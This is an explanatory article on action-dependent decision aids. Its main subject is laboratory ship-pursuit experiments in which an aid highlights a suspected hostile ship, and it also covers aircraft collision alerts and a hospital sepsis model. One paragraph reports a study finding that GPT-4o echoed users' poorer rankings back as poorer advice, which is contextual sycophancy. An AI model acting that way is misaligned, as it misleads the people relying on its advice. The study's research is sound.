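# Decision aids whose accuracy depends on the user's own actions

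## What it means for an aid's accuracy to depend on its user

Some decision aids (devices or programs that advise a person who then decides) identify threats partly from that person's own actions. For example, a ship's officer steers among other vessels while an aid highlights the one that seems to be following her. If she happens to steer alongside a harmless patrol ship, their tracks match and the aid highlights the patrol ship. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe a laboratory version of this task that they built, and note that users have to choose their moves thoughtfully to identify the threat accurately.

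Aids like this one are action-dependent, meaning that their error rates, or the share of their warnings that are true, change with what the user does. The user (or operator) is the person who acts, receives the advice and makes the final decision. A strategy is the rule or habit by which the operator chooses actions, such as always steering straight ahead. An accuracy figure for an action-dependent aid therefore holds for one strategy and may be badly wrong for another. The problem also occurs outside naval laboratories, in aircraft collision alerts, process control warnings, and the prediction systems that hospitals and police forces use.

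### The rates that describe an aid

Suppose an aid judges 100 cases, of which 10 are real threats.

| | Aid warns | Aid stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the aid flags, in this table 9 of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is how often the threat occurs among the cases the aid judges, here 10%. The predictive value is the share of the aid's warnings that are true, here 9 of 18, or 50%. Plain accuracy is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, here 90%, but an aid that never gave a warning would also get 90 of the 100 cases right.

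The predictive value follows from the other three rates:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

So an aid's predictive value can change while the device stays the same. With 50 threats among the 100 cases, the same aid would give 45 true warnings and 5 false ones, for a predictive value of 90%. The value is lower when threats are rare. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use the well-known example of mammograms with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of the positive results are true. Many people, including some physicians, give the hit rate when asked for this figure.

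Operators observe the predictive value directly, because they find out which warnings were true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators learn this value fairly well from experience, but not the underlying hit rate and false alarm rate.

Compliance is how often the operator follows the aid when it gives a warning or recommendation. A high rate can mislead, since an operator may agree with a warning because she reached the same conclusion on her own. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore measure how much more willing people are to declare a threat after a warning than when they work without any aid.

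### The assumption of a fixed reliability

Most research on decision aids treats reliability as a property of the aid, which operators should learn so that they can trust the aid to the right degree. Researchers call this calibration. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal software, quotes the standard definition, a correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. Experiments follow the same idea. Researchers usually vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how far people rely on it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for instance, gives the AI a fixed accuracy level in each of three tasks and tracks how people's beliefs about it develop.

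Manzey and colleagues set the predictive value of their alarms at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 by choosing the base rate. When the value is fixed like this and operators cannot check individual alarms, their best policy is to answer every alarm if the value is high enough for the stakes, and otherwise to answer none. Many people instead match probabilities, answering about 80% of alarms if 80% are true. Most of the study's participants left many alarms unanswered when the value was 0.5 or lower and they could not check. Either policy makes sense only if the predictive value stays constant while the operator learns it.

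The accuracy of many devices depends almost entirely on things other than what their users do. For example, a smoke detector in a remote store room responds to smoke regardless of what the guard at the front desk is doing.

The standard way of judging whether an aid is worth having makes the same assumption. It compares the human alone, the aid alone and both together. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, model the user and the aid as two detectors, each with a given sensitivity (the distance between its average readings for threats and for harmless cases, in standard deviations). Two detectors of sensitivity 1 can reach a combined sensitivity of about 1.3. If the aid's sensitivity is 2 and the user's is 1, the combined maximum is about 2.06, so the user adds almost nothing.

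Experiments tend to fall short of even that modest promise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where experimenters had also measured the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

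With an action-dependent aid, it is not obvious what "the aid alone" means. The ship aid has nothing to judge until somebody steers, so anyone who reports its score has to say how the ship was steered. Meyer and Kuchar's calculation is also harder to apply here, because it assumes that the operator's information and the aid's are uncorrelated given the true state of the world. An officer and an aid that watch the same ships respond to the same moves can easily go wrong together, because both lack evidence when a move is uninformative.

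### A test for action dependence

One can test whether an aid is action-dependent by changing what the operator does while holding the outside world fixed, then checking whether the aid's output changes or whether the same output becomes true or false.

Keeping the world "fixed" means that the evaluator holds constant how it is disposed to behave: which ship is hostile, what rule it follows, what course the patrol ships keep and, in a simulation, the random numbers that push ships off course. A pursuing ship's track should still differ between two strategies, because the ship turns when the operator turns. In a chemical plant, the evaluator would hold constant the equipment and the disturbances that hit it, but not the list of faults, since a careful operator may prevent some of them.

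A single pair of runs can show that the output responds to the operator, but to measure the effect on accuracy, the evaluator has to run each strategy through many scenarios and calculate all the rates for each. Comparing the rates also helps to locate the cause. If the hit rate or the false alarm rate changes, the operator's actions are probably affecting the evidence or the alarm rule. If only the base rate and predictive value change, the operator is changing how often the threat arises.

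European aviation engineers ran something close to this test on TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners. When it predicts a collision risk, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit their climb or descent. Many of these advisories come when two aircraft are about to level off safely, 1,000 feet apart. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws* (2011) describes simulated encounters with and without a control law that automatically slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its selected altitude. The slower approach cut the likelihood of an advisory in these level-offs by a factor of 30. The engineers estimated that unwanted advisories over Europe would fall from one per 1,600 flight hours to about one per 50,000. An automatic control law made the change here, not a pilot, but the alerting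 logic works from the aircraft's path, whoever flies it.

Evidence this good is not always available. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. People who started with poorer rankings got poorer advice. Each additional wrong item in a person's first list was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the model's recommendation. The model looks very much like an action-dependent aid here, but the participants made their own starting lists, and people who rank badly may also ask worse questions. A stricter test would give the same model a good list and a bad one for the same scenario, with the same surrounding wording.

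### Four routes from the user's actions to the aid

1. The action draws out the evidence that the aid reads. A pursuer gives itself away by responding, so the ship aid needs informative moves, meaning moves to which a threat and a harmless object would respond differently.
2. The operator's own path is an input to the alarm rule. TCAS II has no access to pilots' intentions or clearances, as FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II) and Nuisance Resolution Advisories* (1994) explains, so a fast climb towards a safe altitude can set it off.
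3. The operator's skill changes how often the threat occurs. A good process operator lets the plant drift out of its limits less often, and with fewer real faults to catch, the same imperfect alarm has a lower predictive value.
4. The operator's earlier decisions are in the data that the aid reads or learns from. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, orders tests, and a prediction model can then pick up the order as a sign of sepsis.

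An aid's accuracy can depend on its user in several ways at once. The operator's moves produce evidence that the ship aid depends on, and the aid's rule also uses those moves directly when it counts how often each ship moved as a pursuer of the operator would have. When the operator runs straight beside a patrol ship, the patrol ship and a pursuer that copies the operator's course move alike, so the rule counts matches for both.

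The hospital case is the easiest to overlook because the aid seems to use only facts about the patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system, on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes this dependence on the doctor's actions from ordinary data leakage, in which developers train or test a model on information it would not have at the moment of prediction. A doctor's order may already be on record at that moment, so a model can pass a check for leakage and still rely on the doctor's suspicion.

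In performative prediction, a related idea, the influence starts with the aid. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses cases in which a prediction prompts an action that changes the outcome, as when a forecast of where crime will happen sends police who then deter it. The user of an action-dependent aid can affect its accuracy before it gives any advice, as the officer in the opening example does when she misleads hers. Both effects can occur together, for instance if police act on a forecast and their reports then become the data for the next one.

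### Misuse and hard cases

An operator can also get poor results from a sound aid, by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses the traditional names for these, misuse and disuse. In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and in some blocks a red or green cue appeared two seconds before each image. The experimenters had set the cues' reliability in advance, so the students could not alter it. In the conditions with the better cues, a student who always followed them would have reached a sensitivity of 3.03, but students who had both cue and image reached only 2.05 in one block and 2.39 in another.

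That whole shortfall arose after the advice arrived, and more trust in the cues would have reduced it. But the ship's officer has already made the advice unreliable by her steering before she sees it, so trusting it more would only make her more confident in accusing the patrol ship.

Accuracy can also vary with the difficulty of the case, whatever the operator does. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. The usual calibration advice, to learn where the aid is weak and rely on it less there, is sound for such differences between patients. An operator whose own actions make the aid less accurate can also act differently and get better advice.

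In practice, errors caused by the operator's actions are hard to distinguish from errors caused by the difficulty of the case, because operators act differently in difficult cases. A crew in crowded water may steer more cautiously and also meet more confusing tracks. The ship's logs would then show the aid's accuracy falling as the steering became more cautious, even if the steering had no effect on it. Separating the two effects requires varying the steering while keeping the traffic the same.

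## The ship experiments: finding a pursuer by moving

In a laboratory, a computer moves all the other ships, so researchers can vary the steering while keeping the traffic the same. Colleen Patton, Christopher Wickens, Benjamin Clegg, C. A. P. Smith and Kayla Noble, most of them at Colorado State University, published studies of such a task in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The earlier studies measured how well people find a hostile ship without an aid. The 2023 study added an aid that highlights the ship most likely to be hostile.

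### The task

The participant sees a cross that marks her own ship and six numbered circles that mark other ships. She clicks an arrow to move one step up, down, left or right, at most once per second, and every other ship takes a step at the same moment. One of the six is hostile, and it does one of two things:

- A hunting ship takes whichever step most reduces its distance from the participant's ship.
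- A shadowing ship copies the participant's step. If she moves left, it moves left, so the distance between them stays the same.

The other five ships ignore her. Three head for fixed points that she cannot see, and two patrol rectangular courses. About a quarter of the time, each of the six ships moves in a random direction instead of following its plan. These random moves imitate tides and winds, and a real pursuer might also vary its course to hide what it is doing.

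The participant makes between five and 35 moves, in any pattern she likes. When she stops, she names the hostile ship and says whether it was hunting or shadowing. She then learns whether her answer was right, but not what the right answer was. Six ships and two behaviours make 12 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 8% of the time.

Every trial contains exactly one hostile ship, so a participant who names the wrong ship both raises a false alarm and misses the real threat. These studies therefore report a single accuracy figure instead of separate hit and false alarm rates. At sea, most ships have no pursuer most of the time, so an aid would also have to detect when there is none.

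If the participant moves right ten times in a row and another ship does the same, that ship may be shadowing her or heading for a point on the right of the screen. If she then moves up several times, a shadowing ship will mostly move up with her, while a ship with its own destination will mostly keep going right. Psychologists call this kind of task dynamic decision making, because each choice affects what the person can learn next. Patton and colleagues compare it to medicine, where a patient's response to a treatment can lead the doctor to revise the diagnosis. They knew of only one earlier study of an automated aid in such a task, by Kleinmuntz and Thomas in 1987.

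### How well people do alone

In *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2021) first measured how well people did without an aid. They made 0%, 25% or 50% of the ships' movement random. Even with no randomness, participants identified the hostile ship only about 60% of the time, and they did worse as randomness increased. So randomness makes the task harder but cannot be the main difficulty. Following six ships and remembering how each responded to the last several moves seems to be hard enough on its own.

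The 2021 study also has the best evidence in the series on which moves help. Participants did better when they varied their direction during a trial but also made some runs of consecutive moves in one direction. This makes sense, because a change of direction separates a shadowing ship from one that happened to be going the same way. A run gives the hostile ship several chances to respond in the same manner, so a single random step does less to hide the pattern. However, participants chose their own moves, and those who moved this way may also have watched the screen more carefully. The finding is also about people's own judgement, so an aid that counts moves exactly might work better with a different mixture.

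The starting distance of the hostile ship matters a great deal if it is hunting and hardly at all if it is shadowing. The group found this in 2021 and in every later study that tested for it. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, explain that a distant hunter barely has to change its heading to keep approaching, so it looks much like a harmless ship on a straight course. Simple geometry supports this explanation. If the hunter is 20 steps directly above the participant's ship and the participant moves one step to the right, the direction from the hunter to the participant changes by about 3 degrees. If the hunter is only three steps above, the same move changes the direction by about 18 degrees.

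How much a move reveals therefore depends on where the ships are. One step sideways can expose a nearby hunter but reveals almost nothing about one at the far edge of the screen, where the participant probably needs to move a long way in one direction. A shadowing ship copies the participant's step at any distance. The researchers also suspect that people see a shadowing ship and their own as joined by an invisible rigid line, which would make the pair easy to track however far apart they are. They mention a real case in which the combat information centre of the USS Stark, an American warship, did not immediately detect the start of a hunting-like approach.

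### Trails and the number of ships

If memory limits accuracy, showing participants where the ships have been should help. The group tested this with history trails, dots and connecting lines that show each ship's last nine positions. In the first experiment of the 2022 study, 33 people did 18 trials with trails and 18 without. They were right 66% of the time with trails and 57% without. They made about the same number of moves in both conditions (15.5 and 15.8), so the trails helped them make better use of the same amount of evidence.

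*History Trails Assist in the Detection of Hostile Intentions* (2021), a conference paper by the same group, reported a notable benefit for hunters that started far away. In the 2022 experiment, however, the trails helped about equally with hunting and shadowing at the longest distances.

Even with trails showing where each ship had been, participants got a third of the answers wrong. Some of these errors may have come from how participants moved. If a participant sails straight ahead the whole time, a ship that is shadowing them and a harmless ship on a parallel course leave trails that look alike.

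In the second experiment, another 33 people looked for the hostile ship among three or six ships. Accuracy was 58% with three and 47% with six, and the difference remained significant after the researchers subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing. The decline was mild compared with one they quote from Gao and colleagues, who studied a similar task in which one "wolf" among several "sheep" pursues the participant. Accuracy in that task fell from 90% to 50% over the same range.

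A later study, *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline. In it, 35 people searched among three, six or nine ships. They were right 53% of the time overall, and their accuracy above chance did not differ significantly with the number of ships. But they made more moves when there were more ships, averaging 15.3 with three, 17.5 with six and 19.8 with nine. They may have made up for the harder search by collecting more evidence. The researchers also consider another explanation, that even three ships were enough to overload people's memory.

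People who made more moves were more accurate in all of these studies, with correlations ranging from 0.12 in the second experiment of 2022 to 0.57 in 2024. Because the correlations compare different people, and patient participants may be better at the task for other reasons, they cannot show how much any one person would gain from ten more moves. Still, participants typically stopped after 15 to 20 of 35 possible moves, even though they got about half of their answers wrong and continuing would have taken only a few seconds.

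### How the aid works

For the 2023 study, the group built an aid that does the remembering and comparing for the user. After every move, it works out which way each of the six ships would have gone if it were a hunter, and checks whether the ship went that way. It does the same for a shadower. It keeps count of the matches for each behaviour, ranks the ships by these counts, and turns the top-ranked ship yellow. If ships tie for the top rank, it picks one at random.

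The yellow highlight first appears at the sixth move because the counts mean little before then and because the researchers wanted participants to gather some evidence themselves, not just wait for the aid. The ranking changes with each move, so the highlight can jump from one ship to another during a trial.

This calculation uses the participant's own step. To detect shadowing, the aid checks only whether a ship moved in the same direction as the participant, so steering alongside a patrol ship can produce the false alarm that Patton and colleagues warn about.

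In an invented example of the mechanism, a participant is near a shadowing ship and a patrol ship that is travelling right. The shadowing ship makes one random move, up on move 3, and the patrol ship makes one, down on move 6. The table counts only the shadowing matches, first for a participant who keeps going right and then for one who turns upwards after three moves.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Matches |
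|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant goes straight | right | right | right | right | right | right | |
| Shadowing ship | right | right | up | right | right | right | 5 |
| Patrol ship | right | right | right | right | right | down | 5 |
| Participant turns | right | right | right | up | up | up | |
| Shadowing ship | right | right | up | up | up | up | 5 |
| Patrol ship | right | right | right | right | right | down | 3 |

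When the participant goes straight, the two ships tie at five matches, so the aid has to pick one at random and highlights the patrol ship half the time. When she turns, the shadowing ship has five matches and the patrol ship has three. The patrol ship's track and the random moves are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from her steering.

More moves generally help because a hostile ship keeps matching the participant's moves about three quarters of the time, while most coincidental matches end. For example, a patrol ship eventually reaches a corner of its rectangle and turns. This doesn't help a participant who stops before the ship reaches the corner or happens to turn with it.

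Patton and colleagues checked the aid by simulating participants who used one of three simple strategies, which were always moving in a straight line, moving in a circle, and moving at random. The aid's average accuracy rose with the number of moves and levelled off at about 94% after about 24 moves. This is the closest the series comes to testing the aid under different strategies, but the researchers give only the average. The aid could have been about equally accurate with all three strategies, or it could have been 98% accurate with two and 86% with the third, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing how to steer.

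In all three strategies, the simulated participant also never reacts to what the other ships do. A person who notices that two ships have both been keeping pace with her can pick a direction in which neither was already heading and see which one follows. The 94% is therefore not an upper limit on what this aid could achieve.

### What happened when people used it

The researchers recruited 128 people online and excluded two who had evidently not been paying attention, leaving 126. None was chosen for naval experience, and the researchers describe them as naive. Each did eight trials without the aid, then 16 with it, then two more without it. For half the participants, the aid came with a short explanation, such as a statement that ship 2 had been shadowing their ship for 13 of the last 15 moves. Participants read in the instructions that the aid became more accurate with more moves, but the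 article mentions no advice about which directions to choose.

The main results were as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the aid | 87% |
| Accuracy of participants with the aid | 75% |
| Trials in which participants agreed with the aid | 87% |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 71% |
| Average moves per trial with the aid | 15.85 |
| Average moves per trial without the aid | 20.01 |

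The aid clearly helped participants, who were right about 25 percentage points more often with it than in their first, unaided trials and needed fewer moves. But they would have found the hostile ship more often by always accepting the aid's choice. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they had to name the behaviour as well as the ship, and they got the behaviour wrong in about 7% of the trials where they found the right ship.

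If participants agreed with the aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of those where it was wrong, they must have agreed in roughly 89% of those where it was right. So they could tell good highlights from bad ones, but only slightly. The researchers point out that 71% is well below the aid's reliability of 87%, and take this as a sign that people were not following it blindly.

Agreement with a wrong highlight also does not necessarily mean too much trust in the aid. A participant who had been sailing alongside a patrol ship would have seen it keep pace with her and might well have picked it without the aid. The study could not distinguish such cases from those in which she had no idea and simply chose the highlighted ship. Distinguishing them would require knowing which ship she would have named on the same tracks without the highlight.

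The aid is probably only part of the reason that people went from about 20 moves to about 16. The researchers attribute the drop to the aid helping people reach correct decisions faster. But everyone did the unaided trials first, and people still made only about 17 moves in the two trials after the aid was removed. If the aid were the whole explanation, they should have gone back to 20 or more. Some of the drop may have come from practice, or from people wanting to finish a 45-minute session. Whatever the cause, participants made fewer moves than the 24 or so that the aid needed to reach its best accuracy in the simulations.

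### Explanations and the loss of the aid

The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy, the number of moves or how often people agreed with the aid. They raised trust a little, from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. People seem to have read them at least once, because they paused longer when the first one appeared (2.3 seconds, against 1.7 for the move before).

Patton and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. People were already good at recognising the behaviour once they knew which ship to watch, so being told the behaviour added little. Reading the text may have competed with remembering the tracks. The participants' moves may also have had too little diagnostic value for the aid's algorithm.

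The last of these could explain more than the researchers suggest. The explanation repeats the aid's own count. If a participant has been running parallel to a patrol ship, the statement that it has shadowed her for 13 of the last 15 moves may be accurate and still lead her to the wrong ship. The message gives her no way to know that the patrol ship would have made most of those moves anyway, and a precise number may even make the coincidence more convincing. When the aid was wrong, people with explanations agreed with it 74% of the time and people without them 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

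The researchers had hoped the aid would also teach people the task by pointing them to a suspicious ship they could then watch, but it did not. In the last two trials, without the aid, participants did significantly worse than in the eight trials before they first saw it. The group that had received explanations got 50% right and the other group 39%, again not a significant difference. The researchers think the task took up so much of people's memory that they had no capacity left for learning.

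There may be a simpler explanation. People made about three fewer moves in those last trials than the unaided average, so they had less evidence than before and no aid to help them use it. They may have got used to stopping when the highlight settled. With only two trials per person, it is hard to say more.

### The missing record of moves

The 2023 article does not report the aid's accuracy for each strategy, either in the simulations or among the participants. It also does not analyze whether participants sailed straight, circled, changed direction at random or tried to test particular suspects, or whether the aid did better for some of them than for others.

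The evidence that this aid's accuracy depends on the user's actions comes from its rule, not from a measured difference between users. The rule is strong evidence because it takes the participant's step as an input, and anyone can work through a case such as the one in the table. The study does not show how large the effect is in practice, because the 87% figure pools the results of 126 people over 16 trials each. If nearly all of them moved in a reasonable way, careless steering may account for few of the aid's errors. If some moved well and others badly, the aid may have been close to perfect for the first group and rather poor for the second.

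The existing data could give a first answer. The program had to register every move for the aid to work, and the researchers offer their data on reasonable request. If the files include the moves, someone could calculate how often the participant changed direction in each trial and how long she travelled alongside a harmless ship, then compare the aid's accuracy between trials. This would only show a correlation, since people may steer differently when the tracks are confusing. But the other five ships ignore the participant, so someone could also rerun each trial with their tracks unchanged, give her a different course, and have the program recalculate the hostile ship's response.

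### A later aid based on machine learning

Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), used the ship task again with a more elaborate aid. The aid had two machine-learning models, one trained on data from shadowing ships and the other on data from hunting ships. Each used 26 features to judge whether a ship was hostile. After the fifth move, the aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow if its confidence was at least 50% and in red if it was at least 75%. Unlike the counting aid, it could highlight several ships at once or none. It showed the hunting model's suspects only if the shadowing model had found none.

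In the first of two experiments with this aid, 50 people searched for a hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 ships. The aid was highlighting the hostile ship at the end of 74% of trials on average, falling from 89% with five ships to 62% with 20. Participants were right 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it. The 74% includes trials in which the aid had highlighted more than one ship and the participant still had to choose between them, so it isn't directly comparable with the 43%.

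The aid raised accuracy by about the same amount in easy and hard trials, from 36% to 54% with five ships and from 16% to 35% with 20. When participants could choose whether to switch it on, they did so in 52% of the trials with five ships and 63% of those with 20. The 63% is surprisingly low, given that people got only 16% of those trials right without the aid. In the second experiment, with 2, 15 or 28 ships, Patton found that people used the aid more when they were less confident in their own ability, and that trust in the aid was a weaker predictor of use.

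These experiments tested when people choose to use an aid and did not compare ways of moving, but one detail of the set-up is relevant to why the aid made mistakes. Some of the harmless ships headed for the point where the participant's own ship had started. While she stayed near that point, such a ship approached her much as a hunter would, and no model can distinguish two ships that make the same moves, however many features it uses. She could tell them apart only by travelling well away from her starting position and seeing which ships changed course to follow. More ships on the screen would usually mean more harmless ships of this kind, so some of the fall from 89% to 62% may be due to participants who did not travel far enough.

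## Calculating the aid's accuracy for each way of moving

An evaluator who knows an aid's rule and has a model of how threats and harmless ships move can calculate the aid's accuracy for any strategy before anyone uses it. The counting aid from the ship task is simple enough to work through by hand in a small case.

### The chance of a match on each move

The following example is an illustration and doesn't reconstruct Patton and colleagues' simulation. It has only two ships, a shadowing ship and a patrol ship that travels right without reaching a corner during the trial. Each ship follows its plan on 75% of moves. On the other 25%, it steps in a direction drawn at random from all four, including the planned one. The aid counts how often each ship steps in the same direction as the user, and after six moves it highlights the ship with the higher count. If the counts are equal, it picks at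 random.

The shadowing ship's planned move is the same as the user's, so it matches her whenever it follows its plan and a quarter of the time when it moves at random. Its chance of a match is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.8125, whichever way she moves.

The patrol ship's chance depends on her choice:

- If she moves right, the patrol ship matches her with the same probability, 0.8125.
- If she moves in any other direction, it matches her only through a lucky random step, with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

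Her strategy affects the result only through the number of moves on which she goes right.

### From matches to errors

The aid is wrong if the patrol ship has more matches than the shadowing ship, and half the time when they tie:

chance of error = P(patrol count > shadowing count) + ½ × P(patrol count = shadowing count)

If all six moves are to the right, both ships have the same chance of a match every time. Neither is more likely to end up with more matches, so the chance of error is exactly 50%.

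If three of the six go right, the counts have these probabilities:

| Number of matches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing ship has this count | <0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 23.0% | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| Patrol ship has this count | 0.5% | 7.2% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 9.2% | 0.6% | <0.1% |
| Aid is wrong if the patrol ship has this count | <0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.9% | 51.3% | 85.6% |

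The bottom row is calculated from the first. For example, if the patrol ship has four matches, the aid is wrong whenever the shadowing ship has three or fewer (8.4%) and half the time when it also has four (half of 23.0%). The total is 19.9%. Multiplying the second row by the third in each column and adding the results gives about a 4.9% chance of error. If none of the six moves goes right, the same calculation gives 0.07%, or about one trial in 1,300.

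These figures depend on the details of the model. Patton and colleagues say their random moves go in some direction other than the planned one, which would make the chances of a match 0.75 and 0.083. The error would then be 8.7% instead of 4.9% with three of six moves alongside the patrol ship, and still 50% with all six alongside.

### Why a longer run does not help

When the user moves alongside the patrol ship, the shadowing ship has a 15% chance of gaining a match on its rival and an equal chance of losing one, so its expected lead stays at zero however many such moves the user makes. When the user moves in any other direction, the shadowing ship gains a match 76% of the time and loses one about 1% of the time, so its lead grows by an average of 0.75 matches per move.

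| How the user moves | Error after 6 moves | Error after 12 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always alongside the patrol ship | 50% | 50% |
| Alongside until the last move, then turns | 29% | 35% |
| Alongside for half of the moves | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Never alongside | 0.07% | <0.01% |

In the second row, the longer trial gives the worse result. The parallel moves do not favour either ship, but they add chance variation to the counts, which the one informative move at the end must outweigh. Similarly, three informative moves alone would give an error of 1.4%, and adding three parallel ones raises it to 4.9%. An aid could avoid this by ignoring moves on which all its suspects would have done the same thing, but the published aid gives every match equal weight.

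In 2023, the researchers told users that the aid improves with more moves. That statement could therefore mislead someone who is running beside a patrol ship.

### How much a single move reveals

The same idea works for aids that don't count matches. Suppose the user moves up while watching a ship that may be shadowing her or just travelling right.

- If the ship steps up, this is 13 times as likely for a shadowing ship as for one travelling right (0.8125 against 0.0625), so the odds that it is shadowing her rise by a factor of 13.
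- If it steps right, the odds fall by a factor of 13.
- If it steps left or down, the odds stay the same, because both kinds of ship do this equally rarely.

The expected amount of evidence is the average of the logarithm of these factors. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all responses of P(response if threat) × log₂ [P(response if threat) / P(response if harmless)]

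For a move up, the divergence is (0.8125 − 0.0625) × log₂ 13, or about 2.8 bits, which corresponds to the odds rising roughly sevenfold per move. For a move to the right, the threat and the harmless ship have the same probability of each response, so every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the move provides no evidence. A move is informative if its divergence is above zero, and the larger the divergence, the fewer moves the aid should need.

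To calculate another aid's accuracy, an evaluator needs the probability of each response from a threat and from a harmless object, for each action the user might take. These probabilities are often hard to find, and for real pursuers they may be little better than guesses.

### Choosing moves as experiments

In *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959), the statistician Herman Chernoff worked out how to choose actions based on the information they provide. He had in mind scientists who use early results to design more informative experiments, but a user steering among suspects is in much the same position.

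Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, explains the method. In the terms of the ship task it goes like this:

1. After each move, find the ship that currently best fits the evidence of being hostile.
2. For each possible next move, calculate the divergence between this explanation and each rival explanation.
3. Choose the move for which the smallest of these divergences is as large as possible, so that even the rival that is hardest to exclude loses ground.
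4. Stop when the expected loss from deciding now is about as small as the cost of another move.

Sometimes no single direction is informative about every rival. Suppose the four rivals are travelling right, left, up and down. If the user keeps going in one of these directions, her moves match one rival's and give no information about it. If she divides her moves equally between the four directions, three quarters of her moves are informative about each rival, and she gains about 2.1 bits per move against each. Chernoff's method covers such cases because it chooses among random mixtures of experiments as well as single ones.

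Later researchers call the problem active hypothesis testing. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) studies a special case, the search for one abnormal process among several, which closely resembles the search for one hostile ship.

The user may be able to follow a plan made in advance, or she may have to react to what she sees. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, proved that with two hypotheses and a fixed, large number of observations, repeating the single best action does as well as adapting. They also found an example with three hypotheses in which adapting is strictly better. The ship task has 12 possible answers, so adapting could help there too.

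### Where the theory fits the ship task badly

Chernoff's guarantee assumes that every available action distinguishes between every pair of hypotheses to some extent. A course parallel to a patrol ship breaks this assumption. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, relax the assumption by splitting the search into two phases. The decision maker starts with actions that together can distinguish every pair, and concentrates on the leading hypothesis only after reaching a certain level of confidence. For someone steering a ship, this would mean trying several directions before testing a particular suspect.

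The guarantee also concerns very large numbers of observations, and a trial in the ship task has at most 35. Chernoff pointed out that his method gives an estimate the same weight whether it is based on a few observations or many, so an early wrong guess can lead to a series of uninformative experiments. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot compared his method with one by Box and Hill, which chooses the experiments expected to most reduce the overall uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. They simulated problems such as finding the one odd coin in a group. According to Chernoff, the Box–Hill method did better when trials were short enough to leave an error rate of roughly 5%. Meeter and colleagues also found that minor changes to Chernoff's procedure improved its results.

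Much of this literature also assumes that an action affects only what the observer sees, and that she can repeat it under the same conditions. But moving a ship changes the positions from which the next move starts. Suppose a hunting ship is 20 steps directly above the user and she keeps going right. Ignoring random moves, the hunting ship comes straight down for about the first ten moves, because the vertical gap is still larger than the horizontal one, and then starts to step sideways. A harmless ship bound for the bottom of the screen would also come straight down, so the user learns nothing from any of those first moves by itself, but she has to make them to reach the later moves that distinguish the two ships.

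A rule that picks each move for its immediate information would therefore give no reason to start such a run. Chernoff describes the less short-sighted alternative of asking whether an experiment would be worth choosing if one could repeat it several times. This may help explain why participants in the 2021 study did better when they combined changes of direction with runs in one direction.

The drawbacks of gathering information can matter too. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) considers a system that incurs a penalty for each process it observes, and finds that Chernoff's test always observes all of them because it does not account for this penalty. In the ship task, every move carries the same penalty, but a real captain would have to weigh the information gained from a detour against the fuel, delay and risk of collision.

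### The naval parallel: tracking by bearings alone

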